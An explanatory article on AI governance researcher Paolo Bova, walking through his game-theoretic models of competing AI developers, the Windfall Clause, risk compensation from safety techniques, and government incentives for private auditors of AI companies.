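# Paolo Bova: from economics to game-theoretic research on AI governance

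## Education, research groups and the question behind the work

Paolo Bova is a researcher in AI governance, the field that studies how governments, companies and other institutions can steer the development of artificial intelligence. He builds mathematical models of competing AI developers to study which policies would give them an incentive to take more care. He focuses on transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change most important aspects of life and society in a practically irreversible way. He trained as an economist, belongs to Modeling Cooperation, a small independent research group, and has been working towards a doctorate in computer science at Teesside University in the north-east of England.

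### From Cambridge to Teesside

Bova earned a bachelor's degree in economics at Trinity College, Cambridge. In his Foresight Institute profile, *Paolo Bova*, he writes that he graduated in 2019 and calls himself an early-career independent researcher. Also in 2019, the people who became Modeling Cooperation began working together after taking part in the AI Safety Camp, where small teams try out research on AI risks. The group does not name the members who attended, so Bova may have been at the camp or joined afterwards.

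By August 2021 he was the first author of one of the group's technical reports, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), which studied a pledge by AI firms to donate a large share of any extremely large future profits. On 4 August 2022, he and several colleagues posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, to present a web application about competing AI developers. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* credits Bova and four other researchers with the underlying model, in which better safety technology can tempt firms to take greater risks.

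Bova probably moved to Teesside in October 2022. He writes in his profile that he is starting a PhD "in October" but gives no year. He cites the Windfall Clause preprint there, so the year cannot be earlier than 2021. His first paper with Teesside colleagues, *Both eyes open*, is dated 6 March 2023, which makes a start after October 2022 unlikely. His forum profile had the same wording beside the August 2022 post, which suggests 2022 rather than 2021, though the profile may have been out of date.

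Bova is based in the School of Computing, Engineering and Digital Technologies. Alessandro Di Stefano, an associate professor there, lists him among the doctoral students he supervises or co-supervises. Di Stefano wrote his own thesis, at the University of Catania, on the evolution of social behaviour on networks. Bova's other senior collaborator is The Anh Han, who has worked at Teesside since 2014 and, by his own account, became a professor in May 2021. Teesside University also names Han as lead of its Center for Digital Innovation. Han's *Publications* page lists four papers from 2023 and 2024 that he wrote with Bova and Di Stefano, all on incentives for overseeing AI companies. Neither Han nor the university states on their public pages that he also supervises Bova's thesis, so the evidence shows only that he is a co-author.

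The topic of Bova's thesis has changed. Its original title, "Understanding dynamics of AI Safety development through behavioural and network modelling", named a very broad subject and two methods, modelling how developers behave and how their connections with each other affect what they do. Di Stefano's description, on a page current in February 2026, keeps the networks but adds markets for private regulation and the design of incentives. In the newest description, from a Modeling Cooperation fundraising appeal of about April 2026, the thesis examines how early warning systems can de-escalate competition between developers. These systems are procedures that turn test results into a signal that a serious AI risk is near.

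So the project, which began with a pair of methods, now centres on a particular policy instrument. It is unclear how complete the change is, because people appealing to donors have reason to put the most topical part of a thesis first, and the earlier work on auditors may well fill some of its chapters. There is also no public sign that Bova has submitted the thesis. The appeal calls him a PhD candidate, and Di Stefano listed him among current students while noting separately that another student, Stephen Varey, had finished in June 2025.

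It is also unknown who pays for Bova's doctorate. Teesside University's page for *An empirical study of safe development behaviours*, a research project that began in May 2023, lists one output, a 2024 article by Bova, Di Stefano and Han. The university also records several grants to Han, including one from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. None of this establishes that a grant supports Bova.

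### Modeling Cooperation

Modeling Cooperation is a tiny organisation that describes its purpose as research on "improving cooperation in competition" for the development of transformative AI. Jonas Emanuel Müller, a software engineer with more than two decades of experience, leads its work on AI competition. Tanja Rüegg manages communications and reporting to funders while also working as chief operating officer of a data analytics firm. Benjamin Harack was the third author of the Windfall Clause report and listed the group as his affiliation, but the 2026 appeal names only Müller, Bova and Rüegg as team members. Robert Trager, a professor who co-directs the AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford, is an outside collaborator. He worked with Bova on the model of safety and performance and with the group on the web application.

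The group now works mostly on software for Intelligence Rising, a simulation game in which participants play government leaders and company executives during the development of advanced AI. Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge and the UK AI Security Institute, runs the workshops with a team at Technology Strategy Roleplay. About 1,000 people have taken part over five years. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers observed that a race generally emerges between the players' firms, which stress safety to governments but often give it low priority internally. Because this behaviour comes from role-play in a designed game, it is weak evidence about real companies, but it makes the problem vivid to the officials and executives who attend, which is the purpose of the workshops.

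Modeling Cooperation provides the platform that facilitators use to set up and run these sessions. In an update from about early November 2026, the group reported that facilitators can now edit the descriptions of technologies and policies during a workshop, and that participants can assign research resources publicly or in secret. The group also maintains three interactive models of AI competition on its website. In its public accounts, it presents the software as a joint product without specifying Bova's share in building it, and describes him by his doctoral research.

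Most of the group's money comes from philanthropy. Over six years it received more than $400,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Foresight Institute and the EAF Fund. Convergence Analysis, another research organisation, is its fiscal sponsor and receives and administers grants on its behalf. In its 2026 appeal, the group sought $26,000 from the public, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund had promised to match. One donor gave the entire $26,000 and two others added $300 between them. With the match, the donations pay for about seven months of work on a yearly budget of roughly $90,000, which covers a lead research engineer, a part-time developer and a part-time operations lead. The group had warned that its research on competition would pause or wind down without this funding.

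### His stated reasons

In the Future of Life Institute's profile *Paolo Bova*, Bova explains why he does this work. The profile is undated, but he describes the web application of August 2022 as recent. He is concerned about catastrophes, including existential ones, and about a future that locks in a great deal of suffering, "especially but not limited to non-human animals".

One reason Bova gives for focusing on governance is that the time left to govern AI could be short if developers feel strong pressure to build the most capable systems. Good governance, in his view, would give researchers the time and resources to find and spread solutions to long-term risks. The argument depends on developers feeling that pressure, and in much of his research Bova tries to work out how strong it is and what would weaken it.

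Some of Bova's colleagues share his concern for animals. Müller once chaired the board of Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses animal charities, and Modeling Cooperation proposed a project to simulate the effects of transformative AI on farmed animals but did not get funding for it. The model in the 2021 report includes the payoffs to firms and the chance of disaster, but does not consider animals separately. Bova does not explain in any of these profiles how he turned from economics to AI.

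### Games, races and imitation

Game theory can describe the competitive pressure in Bova's argument exactly. A game here is any situation in which each player's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. A modeller defines a game by specifying the players, the choices open to them, and the payoff each player gets from every combination of choices.

Take two equally able firms that want to launch the same powerful AI system. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. The firm that finishes first earns 100 and the other earns nothing. Each can be careful, and test its system fully, or hasty. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one is hasty, it wins for certain. A careful winner launches safely, while a hasty winner runs a 30% risk of a disaster that wipes out the prize. On average, then, a firm earns:

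| The firm's own choice | If its rival is careful | If its rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 | 0 |
| Hasty | 70 | 35 |

A firm earns more by being hasty whatever its rival does. It gets 70 rather than 50 if the rival is careful, and 35 rather than 0 if the rival is hasty. Two firms that each maximize their own payoff will therefore both be hasty and earn 35 each, although both would have earned 50 by being careful. Mutual haste is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual care is not an equilibrium, because either firm could raise its payoff from 50 to 70 by being hasty. The table leaves out the harm a disaster would do to people outside the two firms.

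The example is a very small AI race, in which developers gain by finishing first and can move faster by neglecting safety. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which each firm shifts resources from safety to speed as more firms enter the market. Some critics fear that talk of a "race" encourages developers to behave as if they were in one. Bova and colleagues acknowledged this concern in 2021 and mostly wrote of a "competition" for transformative AI.

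Even a high risk of disaster may not make firms careful. Suppose the risk of disaster after a hasty win is 60%. A hasty firm facing a careful rival now earns 40, less than the 50 it would get from care, so mutual care has become a Nash equilibrium. But mutual haste is still an equilibrium, because two hasty firms earn 20 each and a firm that switched to care alone would lose the race and earn nothing. Rational players could settle on either, and the definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which.

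Economists usually assume that players know the game and choose the best reply to what they expect from others. Evolutionary game theory drops that assumption. Bischi and Sbragia (2023) define its subject as large populations whose members repeatedly interact in pairs. In the version relevant to Bova's work, firms copy whichever strategies have been earning more, so they don't need to calculate an equilibrium. The modeller tracks the shares of careful and hasty firms over time to see where they end up.

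With the 30% risk, imitation leads to the same outcome as calculation. If nine firms in ten are careful, a careful firm earns 45 on average across its encounters and a hasty one 66.5, so others copy the hasty firms. Hasty firms still earn more than careful ones as their share grows, so the copying continues until no careful firms remain. With the 60% risk, the outcome depends on how many firms are careful at the start. Care spreads if the share is above two-thirds and dies out if it is below. For example, careful firms earn 40 and hasty ones 36 when four firms in five are careful, but 25 and 30 when only half are. In this simple model, a government could therefore stop intervening once it had raised the careful share above two-thirds, because imitation would then spread care to the remaining firms. With the 30% risk, it would have to keep changing the payoffs permanently.

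Han had been applying this method to AI before Bova came to Teesside. In *To regulate or not* (2019), he and three colleagues modelled a race in which unsafe developers move faster but may suffer a disaster and lose their gains. They varied, among other things, the time until someone reaches the goal. They used a model because too little data existed on a race still in its early stages. In *Evolutionary game theory* (2023), an overview of the method, Han writes that regulation is needed where safe behaviour is "preferred but not selected", as with the two firms facing a 30% risk. He is equally interested in where regulation is unnecessary, and in the Future of Life Institute's profile *The Anh Han* he gives avoiding over-regulation as one use for such models.

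A reader may fairly doubt the assumption of imitation. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI systems, and nobody can learn by trial and error from a catastrophe that happens once. The assumption is easier to accept for a long series of smaller contests, such as races to bring AI products to market, in which companies see what has paid off for others. Assuming that players calculate their best move is hardly more realistic, since they would have to understand a game whose risks even specialists cannot measure. The Teesside project that began in 2023 set out to compare the theoretical predictions with how people behave in a simulated AI competition with real incentives.

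Bova knew of the evolutionary approach before he adopted it. His 2021 report with Müller and Harack used rational players throughout, but the three cited Han's models as evidence that firms which learn from one another also tend to neglect safety. They added that Han's model, too, would suit an analysis of the Windfall Clause.

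## Modelling competition between AI firms, 2019 to 2022

In their 2021 report, Bova, Müller and Harack added a policy to an existing model of an AI race. The model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a 2013 technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford that a journal published in 2016.

### The race model

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and some maximum, which represents its speed if it took no precautions. It then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI works without a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins.

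A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and avoids disaster. Everyone gets 0 if the winner causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind losing to a safe rival, and at e = 1 it considers that loss as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.6, the second team can overtake by dropping its own safety to just under 0.4. Winning is then worth almost 0.4 to it, while losing is worth half of 0.6, or 0.3, so it overtakes. If the leader chooses 0.4 instead, the second team would have to drop to 0.2 to win, and since losing is also worth 0.2, it gains nothing by overtaking. The leader's safety in equilibrium is therefore its lead divided by enmity, or 1 if the lead is at least as large as enmity. In this example, the chance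 of disaster is 60%, and a narrower lead or greater enmity would raise it.

The teams in this model are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, even its own. With two teams, a maximum capability of 2 and enmity of 0.5, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of zero in that case, 19% if each team knows only its own capability, and 23% if all capabilities are public. Risk is highest when capabilities are public because teams that can see they are closely matched take fewer safety precautions.

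### Adding a Windfall Clause

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause in a 2020 report from the Future of Humanity Institute. They defined a windfall as income above a substantial fraction of the world's economic output, for example 1%. Their original aim was to distribute wealth more fairly. Bova and colleagues asked whether the clause would also make the race safer.

They added two numbers to the model. One is the share of the prize that the winner pledges to give away. The other, donation enmity, measures how much a firm minds the prize going to the agreed causes, on the same scale as enmity towards a rival. At a donation enmity of 0.4, a donated prize is worth 0.6 to a firm, whichever firm donates it.

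A pledge makes winning less valuable, but it also narrows the gap between winning and losing, and this gap is what drives firms to take risks. Say the pledge is half the prize, donation enmity is 0.4 and enmity is 0.5. A safe win is now worth 0.8 to the winner, made up of 0.5 kept and 0.3 from the donated half. A rival's safe win is worth 0.55 to the loser, made up of 0.25 from the half the rival keeps and the same 0.3 from the donation. The gap has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.25. As a fraction of what winning is worth, it is 0.31, and this fraction takes the place of enmity in the firms' decisions. In general:

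effective enmity = e × (1 − pledge) / (1 − pledge × donation enmity)

The leader with a lead of 0.2 now chooses a safety level of 0.64 instead of 0.4. Although it is giving away half the prize, its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.51, and its rival's rises from 0.20 to 0.35. If the firms pledge the whole prize, effective enmity is zero, so no firm has a reason to hurry and safety is complete.

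Whether firms would agree to a full pledge depends on the payoff they expect without one. In the main example, with two firms, a maximum capability of 2 and enmity of 0.5, expected safety is about 0.77. A safe outcome is worth 1 to the winner and 0.5 to the loser, and each firm is equally likely to win, so its expected payoff is about 0.58. Under a full pledge, each firm is certain to get 1 minus its donation enmity, so both gain from signing if donation enmity is below about 0.42. The likelihood of a windfall doesn't affect this comparison, because firms owe nothing under the clause until a windfall arrives.

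The limit rises as the race gets more dangerous. The table uses the same formulas and changes one feature of the example at a time.

| Race | Expected safety without a clause | Expected payoff without a clause | Highest donation enmity at which firms gain from a full pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms, maximum capability 2, enmity 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Three firms | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
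| Enmity of 1 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Maximum capability of 1 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

With three firms in the race, each would sign even if it disliked the donations slightly more than a rival's victory, but with only two, each would have to like the donations somewhat better than that. Bova and colleagues warned policymakers against the perverse conclusion that they should make the race more dangerous to get signatures.

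The results above apply to an "early" clause, which firms sign before they know who is ahead. Firms sign a "late" clause after capabilities are public, so they can fit the pledge to the actual lead. The limit on donation enmity is then 1/(1 + the leader's original safety), which never falls below 0.5. For example, a leader who would otherwise have chosen a safety of 0.5 will accept some clause that guarantees full safety as long as donation enmity is below 0.67. At a donation enmity of 0.4, a pledge of 62.5% is enough and raises the leader's payoff from 0.5 to 0.75.

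### Would firms sign, and would the winner pay?

A firm might hope that others will sign while it stays out and keeps any prize it wins. To address this, Bova and colleagues used an assurance contract, under which the clause takes effect only if every competitor joins, so a firm that refuses cannot free-ride on the others. However, a single refusal can block the whole scheme, and a state-backed laboratory might refuse. The three left clauses that cross borders, or include competitors other than firms, to future research.

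They also argued that firms would stick to an early clause once capabilities became known, because the incentive to join a late one is usually stronger. This doesn't quite follow, because a leader may be willing to sign some clause and still dislike the one it has already signed. By the paper's equations, a leader prefers a full pledge to no clause only if its donation enmity is no more than 1 minus its safety without the clause. In the main example, where donation enmity is 0.4, any leader whose safety would have been above 0.6 would prefer no clause. This happens in 72% of possible capability draws. In 56% of draws, the leader is so far ahead that it would have been fully safe anyway, so any pledge only costs it money.

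But the clause matters least in those draws, so the practical case for an early clause holds up better than the argument that it is credible. If every such leader pulled out and the race continued without a clause, the overall chance of disaster would be about 3%, compared with 23% if nobody had ever signed.

The harder problem is holding the winner to its pledge after the race, when it always does better by keeping the prize. If firms expect the winner to break its word, the pledge doesn't lower effective enmity. O'Keefe and colleagues had already worried that such a firm might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. Bova and colleagues replied that firms gain so much from a credible clause that they have a strong incentive to find a way to commit themselves. That incentive is a reason to look for a commitment device, but it doesn't show that one exists.

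The 2021 result also depends on the particular race. The three attributed the large gains from strong pledges to how sharply safety responds to enmity in Armstrong's full-information model. The safety of a full pledge is fairly robust, since it should hold in any race where firms cut corners only because they want to win. Firms' willingness to sign is less robust. If the two firms in the example would have been fully safe without a clause, each would expect 0.75, and the donation enmity limit would be 0.25 instead of 0.42. A donated prize would then have to be worth at least three-quarters as much to a firm as one it kept.

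Larks, in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputed a different assumption. Larks expected that management would in practice decide where the money went. The clause would then transfer profits from a broad group of shareholders to the chief executive, who could spend large sums on political causes. Rival executives, many of whom disagree about politics, would fear losing the race more than they would without the clause. Owning some of the winner's shares would also no longer console them.

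In the model's terms, Larks disputed the assumption by Bova and colleagues that winners and losers have the same donation enmity. If a donated prize is worth 1 to the executive who controls it and 0.3 to a rival, a full pledge raises effective enmity from 0.5 to 0.7, and the leader with a lead of 0.2 cuts its safety from 0.40 to 0.29. The 2021 report noted that donation enmity depends on who chooses the causes, but it didn't model a winner who chooses alone. Larks suggested fixing the beneficiaries in advance and making them the same for every firm. This would restore the shared donation enmity that the result depends on, but the competitors would have to agree on a list.

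### When safer techniques invite more risk

Bova's next model dealt with technical research instead of money. He wrote the working paper *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research* (August 2022) with Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. The paper describes the model behind Modeling Cooperation's web application, where users set the parameters of two scenarios and compare the outcomes on a graph.

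In its announcement, Modeling Cooperation imagined that researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems with human values, and that every company and government learns about it. It asked why the systems that companies deploy a few years later might still be as risky as before.

The group's answer is risk compensation, the tendency to take more risk when an activity becomes safer. Cyclists with helmets may ride a little faster but usually keep most of the safety benefit, whereas competing developers can lose all of it. Each developer can use the new technique to build a more powerful system at the old level of risk, and each knows that its rivals can do the same.

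An invented example shows how competition can cancel the entire benefit of a safety breakthrough. Two firms choose how powerful to make their systems. A firm's chance of winning is its share of their combined performance, and it earns something only if it wins and avoids disaster. Each unit of performance adds one percentage point to its risk of disaster. In equilibrium, each firm chooses about 33 units and runs a 33% risk. If a breakthrough halves the risk per unit, each firm doubles its performance to about 67 units and still runs a 33% risk.

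The outcome changes if there is a ceiling on performance, which Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary. If no firm in the example can get beyond 40 units, the same breakthrough cuts the risk to 20%. Small safety insights may therefore do nothing until they are large enough to bring firms to the boundary, after which every further insight helps. This is rather uncomfortable for safety researchers at careful companies, because reckless firms are already at the boundary and become safer with better techniques, while cautious firms still have room to use the improvement to raise performance.

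In the model, a breakthrough can increase total risk only if the technique works at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins. The group considered this highly unlikely in practice. The model also leaves out the possibility that a safety technique moves the boundary itself, which would remove some of the benefit. An insight can reduce risk if it doesn't carry over to more powerful systems, or if only the leader receives it.

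Risk compensation does not happen in every race, either. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a technique that halved how much safety slows development would double the leader's safety, up to the maximum of 1, because a rival would gain only half as much speed by cutting corners. In the invented example, by contrast, each percentage point of risk adds twice as much performance after the breakthrough as before. The effect of a real technique therefore depends on whether it makes recklessness more or less rewarding, and determining that requires evidence about the technique.

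### Later race models

In Armstrong's race, the highest score always wins, so luck plays no part. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption. Bova commented on a draft of the paper. It models two states instead of firms and adds decisiveness, which measures how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. Armstrong's public-information race is the limiting case in which decisiveness is infinite.

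This changes the finding about how dangerous knowledge is. When states learn each other's capabilities, they may cut corners if they find they are close, or compete less hard if they find they are far apart. In a very decisive race the first effect is stronger, so public information is riskier than private information. When luck matters more, public information is safer. In one case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, with enmity at 0.9, the switch between these two results comes at a decisiveness of 6.

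They illustrated the argument with the missile race of the 1950s. Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and American planners, who couldn't check, believed they were far behind and built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The example fits the model but doesn't test it, because the three chose their cases as illustrations. In their forum summary, *Information in risky technology races*, they advised readers not to rely too heavily on any single model, including their own.

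Their work is also relevant to the Windfall Clause. Races tend to be less decisive early in a technology's development, and less decisive races are usually safer. Bova, Müller and Harack modelled the most decisive kind of race, so they may have overstated how much firms would gain from signing the clause early, which is when the three researchers most wanted firms to sign.

Later work agrees with the 2021 report on the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, sets out the University of Chicago model mentioned earlier, in which more firms make the race riskier. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they race even though the expected value of reaching the goal is negative. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic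 Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a starker version of this argument, in which the shared risk cancels out of each player's decision about when to deploy, so it has no deterrent effect, however large it is.

The critical number of firms also matters for policy on computing power. Below it, giving each firm more resources speeds up development but lowers the risk of catastrophe, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. Above it, more resources raise the risk. Limiting resources could therefore increase the risk of catastrophe in a market with few firms.

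In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to measure how much of AI laboratories' haste comes from competition for the prize, which a Windfall Clause would weaken. In an illustrative case with three laboratories, the chance of catastrophe is 75% when they race, a figure taken from a scenario rather than estimated, and about 4% when they all follow a common rule on research. Removing the competition before changing anything else closes more than 90% of that gap. The share falls to 69% if the risk at full speed is 25%, and is smaller again if Gan first makes each laboratory bear the full risk it creates. These results are still encouraging for proposals to share the prize.

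Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that rivals slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution, but in Gan's main case they slow only partly, and a voluntary pledge on speed achieves little unless it binds every laboratory. Gan applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan concluded that the audits can reduce risk by making companies put more effort into safety, but that each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

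## How to pay auditors of AI companies: the first Teesside research

In *Both eyes open*, his first research at Teesside, Bova worked out with Di Stefano and Han how a government should pay private auditors of AI companies so that the auditors look hard for unsafe behaviour. They released a preprint in March 2023 and published a revised version in the *Journal of Physics: Complexity* in May 2024. According to the article's credits, Bova contributed the idea, method, software, analysis and first draft, while his co-authors supervised and edited.

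The preprint builds on regulatory markets, which Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed for AI in 2019. In such a market, government sets safety targets and licenses private regulators, and every AI company must buy oversight from one of them. Competition for business is meant to lead regulators to invent better and cheaper ways to test new systems.

But a thorough audit of an advanced system is expensive, and a government may not be able to tell a thorough auditor from a superficial one. If it pays both the same, the superficial auditor makes a larger profit.

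### The race and its dilemma zone

The three adapted the companies' side of the model from the race in *To regulate or not*. They used its short version, in which the final prize is worth far more than anything a company earns along the way. An unsafe company moves s times as fast as a safe one.

Suppose s is 1.5, the risk of disaster is 60%, and the prize is worth 100 per unit of time to a company that wins at the safe speed. Two safe companies earn 50 each on average. Two unsafe companies finish 1.5 times as fast but keep their gains only 40% of the time, so they earn 30 each. If only one is unsafe, it earns 60 and its rival earns nothing. Each company therefore does better by being unsafe, whatever the other does, as in the earlier example of careful and hasty firms.

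Companies as a group prefer safety when the risk is above 1 − 1/s. Imitation leads them to safety only if a safe company would earn more than an unsafe one in a population split evenly between the two, which requires a risk above 1 − 1/(3s). The dilemma zone is the range between these bounds, where society prefers safe development but companies learn to be unsafe. At s = 1.5, it runs from 33% to 78%. At lower risks, speed is better for everyone in the model, and at higher risks, companies learn to be safe without regulation.

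Both versions of *Both eyes open* reverse these inequalities, as if safety were worthwhile when disaster was unlikely. The error doesn't seem to affect the results, because the main example, with a 60% risk and s = 1.5, falls inside the zone only under the correct bounds.

### Bounties and Vigilant Incentives

An auditor in the model moves first and chooses whether to audit well or poorly. Auditing well requires better tools and staff, which lower the auditor's payoff by 1. In the main example, a good auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time and a poor one never does. An auditor that catches a company makes it slow down to half the safe speed.

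Companies see how good their auditor is before they choose how to behave. They can be always safe, always unsafe, or conditional, meaning safe only under a good auditor. In this example, good auditing is enough to deter companies from being unsafe. Under a good auditor, a safe company earns 50 against a safe rival and 40 against an unsafe one, before subtracting the small cost of safety measures. An unsafe company would earn at most 44 against a safe rival and 25 against an unsafe one.

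The government can offer a Bounty Incentive, which it pays only when an auditor catches an unsafe company. Or it can offer a Vigilant Incentive, which it pays to every auditor and takes back from one that misses unsafe behaviour. With a payment of 1.2, auditors earn the following:

| Companies' behaviour | Good auditor, bounty | Poor auditor, bounty | Good auditor, vigilant | Poor auditor, vigilant |
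|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Conditional | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Bounties fail because good auditing removes the violations that auditors are paid to catch. A good auditor facing conditional companies finds no violations and loses 1, so it would do better to audit poorly. A bounty above about 1.67 would make good auditing profitable against companies that are always unsafe, but those companies would then learn to behave well under a good auditor, who would stop earning bounties.

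Under a Vigilant Incentive, a good auditor facing the same conditional companies earns 0.2. A poor auditor earns nothing, because the companies misbehave, it fails to catch them, and the government takes the payment back.

The minimum payment follows from this comparison. A good auditor facing conditional companies gets the payment minus the cost of quality. A poor one keeps the payment only if it catches the unsafe companies anyway. The model sets the chance of this at the square of its detection rate, d, presumably because two companies compete in each race. Good auditing therefore pays if:

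payment > cost of quality / (1 − d²)

With d at 0 and a cost of 1, any payment above 1 is enough. If poor auditors caught half of unsafe companies, the minimum would rise to 1.33 and a payment of 1.2 would no longer be enough.

Bova and his co-authors simulated 50 auditors and 50 companies that learn by imitation. Players copy only others in their own group, and a larger gap in earnings makes copying more likely. Very rarely, a player tries a new behaviour, which either spreads to the whole group or dies out before the next one appears. This lets the researchers calculate how much of the time auditors and companies spend in each combination of behaviours.

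Under bounties, they get stuck with poor auditors and companies that are unsafe in practice. Under Vigilant Incentives, the most common combination is good auditors and conditional companies, but it isn't permanent. Conditional and always-safe companies behave identically while auditors are good, so companies can drift into being always safe. When they do, a poor auditor earns 1.2 and a good one only 0.2, as the table shows, so auditors become complacent and unsafe companies return.

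The 2024 article is broader and treats regulatory markets as one application among several. It calls the private regulators "auditors" and renames Bounty Incentives "Adversarial Incentives". In new tests of the result, good auditing survives when a tenth of the government's money goes on bounties and the rest on Vigilant Incentives, but collapses when the bounties' share is a fifth. The article distinguishes bounties for auditors from the "bug bounties" that software companies pay to outsiders who report security flaws. Bug bounties work well because the companies offer them voluntarily and face no punishment for what turns up. The three warned that a regulator who penalised companies based on such reports could recreate the problem with auditors.

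### Over-regulation and harm to outsiders

Auditing can also slow companies down when society would prefer speed, which the three call over-regulation. This problem gets worse if good auditors catch too many violations or the government pays too much, because auditors then keep punishing companies outside the dilemma zone. In their simulations, a detection rate of around 0.6 best matched companies' behaviour to society's preferences.

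What counts as over-regulation depends on how society's preference is defined, and the basic model includes only the companies' own payoffs. In an illustration using large language models, the three researchers supposed a disaster risk of about 50% and a speed advantage of about 4. At that speed, the dilemma zone covers risks from 75% to 92%. The supposed risk is below that range, so auditing would mostly bring over-regulation, even though a race between unsafe companies would have about a 50% chance of ending in disaster for the winner.

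They therefore also considered harm to outsiders. If this harm is large, for example 20% of society's benefit from getting new AI as soon as possible, auditing improves welfare in many more cases and over-regulation is no longer an important concern. The government can then justify larger payments and stricter detection. For AI that could cause a catastrophe, this version seems much more realistic than the basic one.

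The choice between paid auditors and a government regulator also depends on harm to outsiders. The three gave the regulator the same detection rate and assumed that it always does a good job. Unlike the private market, it eliminates unsafe behaviour throughout the dilemma zone, but it also punishes companies where society prefers speed. Private auditors do better there because they give up when they can't deter anyone. The three concluded from this that a market copes better with uncertainty about risk.

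That conclusion gives a lot of weight to cases where speed is best. When the three averaged welfare to find the best design, they treated every risk from 0 to 100% and every speed advantage from 1 to 5 as equally likely. The dilemma zone covers about 27% of that range, and the region where the companies' payoffs favour speed covers about 60%. Their comparison with a government regulator left out harm to outsiders. If over-regulation matters little once that harm is large, the market loses its main advantage, and the government's better record inside the dilemma zone counts for more. In any case, the three called the market and government regulation complements.

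### What the scheme needs from government

A Vigilant Incentive works only if the government finds out what auditors have missed. Suppose it discovers half of the missed violations. A poor auditor facing conditional companies then keeps its payment half the time, and by the model's logic the minimum payment doubles from 1 to 2. The three acknowledged that governments would need to understand the most advanced systems and monitor companies independently. A government might learn of missed violations from accidents, but the first serious accident could be a catastrophe. Accidents also become rarer as auditors get better at deterring companies, which leaves the government with less evidence for judging the auditors.

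The three also left out collusion. Companies and auditors hire from the same small pool of experts and may come to share the same blind spots. A company racing for an enormous prize could also offer an auditor more for its approval than any government would pay. Bova and his co-authors argued that many auditors would be harder to win over than one agency. This is plausible if the auditors are numerous and independent, but the model doesn't test it.

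The three conceded that large AI companies may plan ahead instead of imitating, but defended imitation as a useful first approximation. The comparison between bounties and Vigilant Incentives doesn't depend on that assumption, because auditors and companies that calculate their best moves reach the same result. It is less certain how well the scheme performs, because when the three cut the number of companies from 50 to 10, behaviour became noisier and fewer auditors were good in the dilemma zone, where society needs them. Cutting the number of auditors to 10 made no difference.

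### Who chooses the auditor?

By 2026, American legislators were considering schemes much like regulatory markets. The AI Frontiers essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes proposals for states to license "independent verification organisations" to certify AI developers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot that lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five of them. Their certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it from liability. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. A California bill that would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits failed, and Virginia has ordered a study.

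Under these schemes, developers would typically choose and pay their own certifiers, and the essay's main objection is that this would give certifiers a financial reason to be lenient. In the Teesside model, companies are matched with an auditor and can't shop around. The three did expect companies to pay more for favourable audits, which was one of their reasons for assuming that good auditing is less profitable. If companies could choose their certifiers, the gap in profit would probably widen, and the government's payment would have to grow with it. The 2024 article shows that Vigilant Incentives can't produce good auditing if the gap exceeds the payment.

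AI Frontiers instead favours compulsory liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk loses money by underestimating it. This resembles an option in the 2024 article, a fine for negligent auditors whose clients cause a disaster. A large enough fine drove out poor auditing at all but the lowest risks. But good auditors need protection from fines for disasters they couldn't have foreseen, or nobody will want to be an auditor. An insurer can't lose more than it owns, so insurance would be a weaker incentive to assess the risk of the largest disasters accurately.

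### Users, journalists and language models

Bova has also co-written several papers with much larger groups. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) added the people who use AI to a model of developers and regulators. Its 11 authors are listed alphabetically, so Bova's second place doesn't indicate his share of the work.

Regulators in the basic version of this model never enforce the rules, however severe the punishment for developers, because enforcement costs them money and earns them nothing. The group tried rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers. This produced some safe development if the AI wasn't too risky for users, but like a bounty, the reward disappears once every developer complies.

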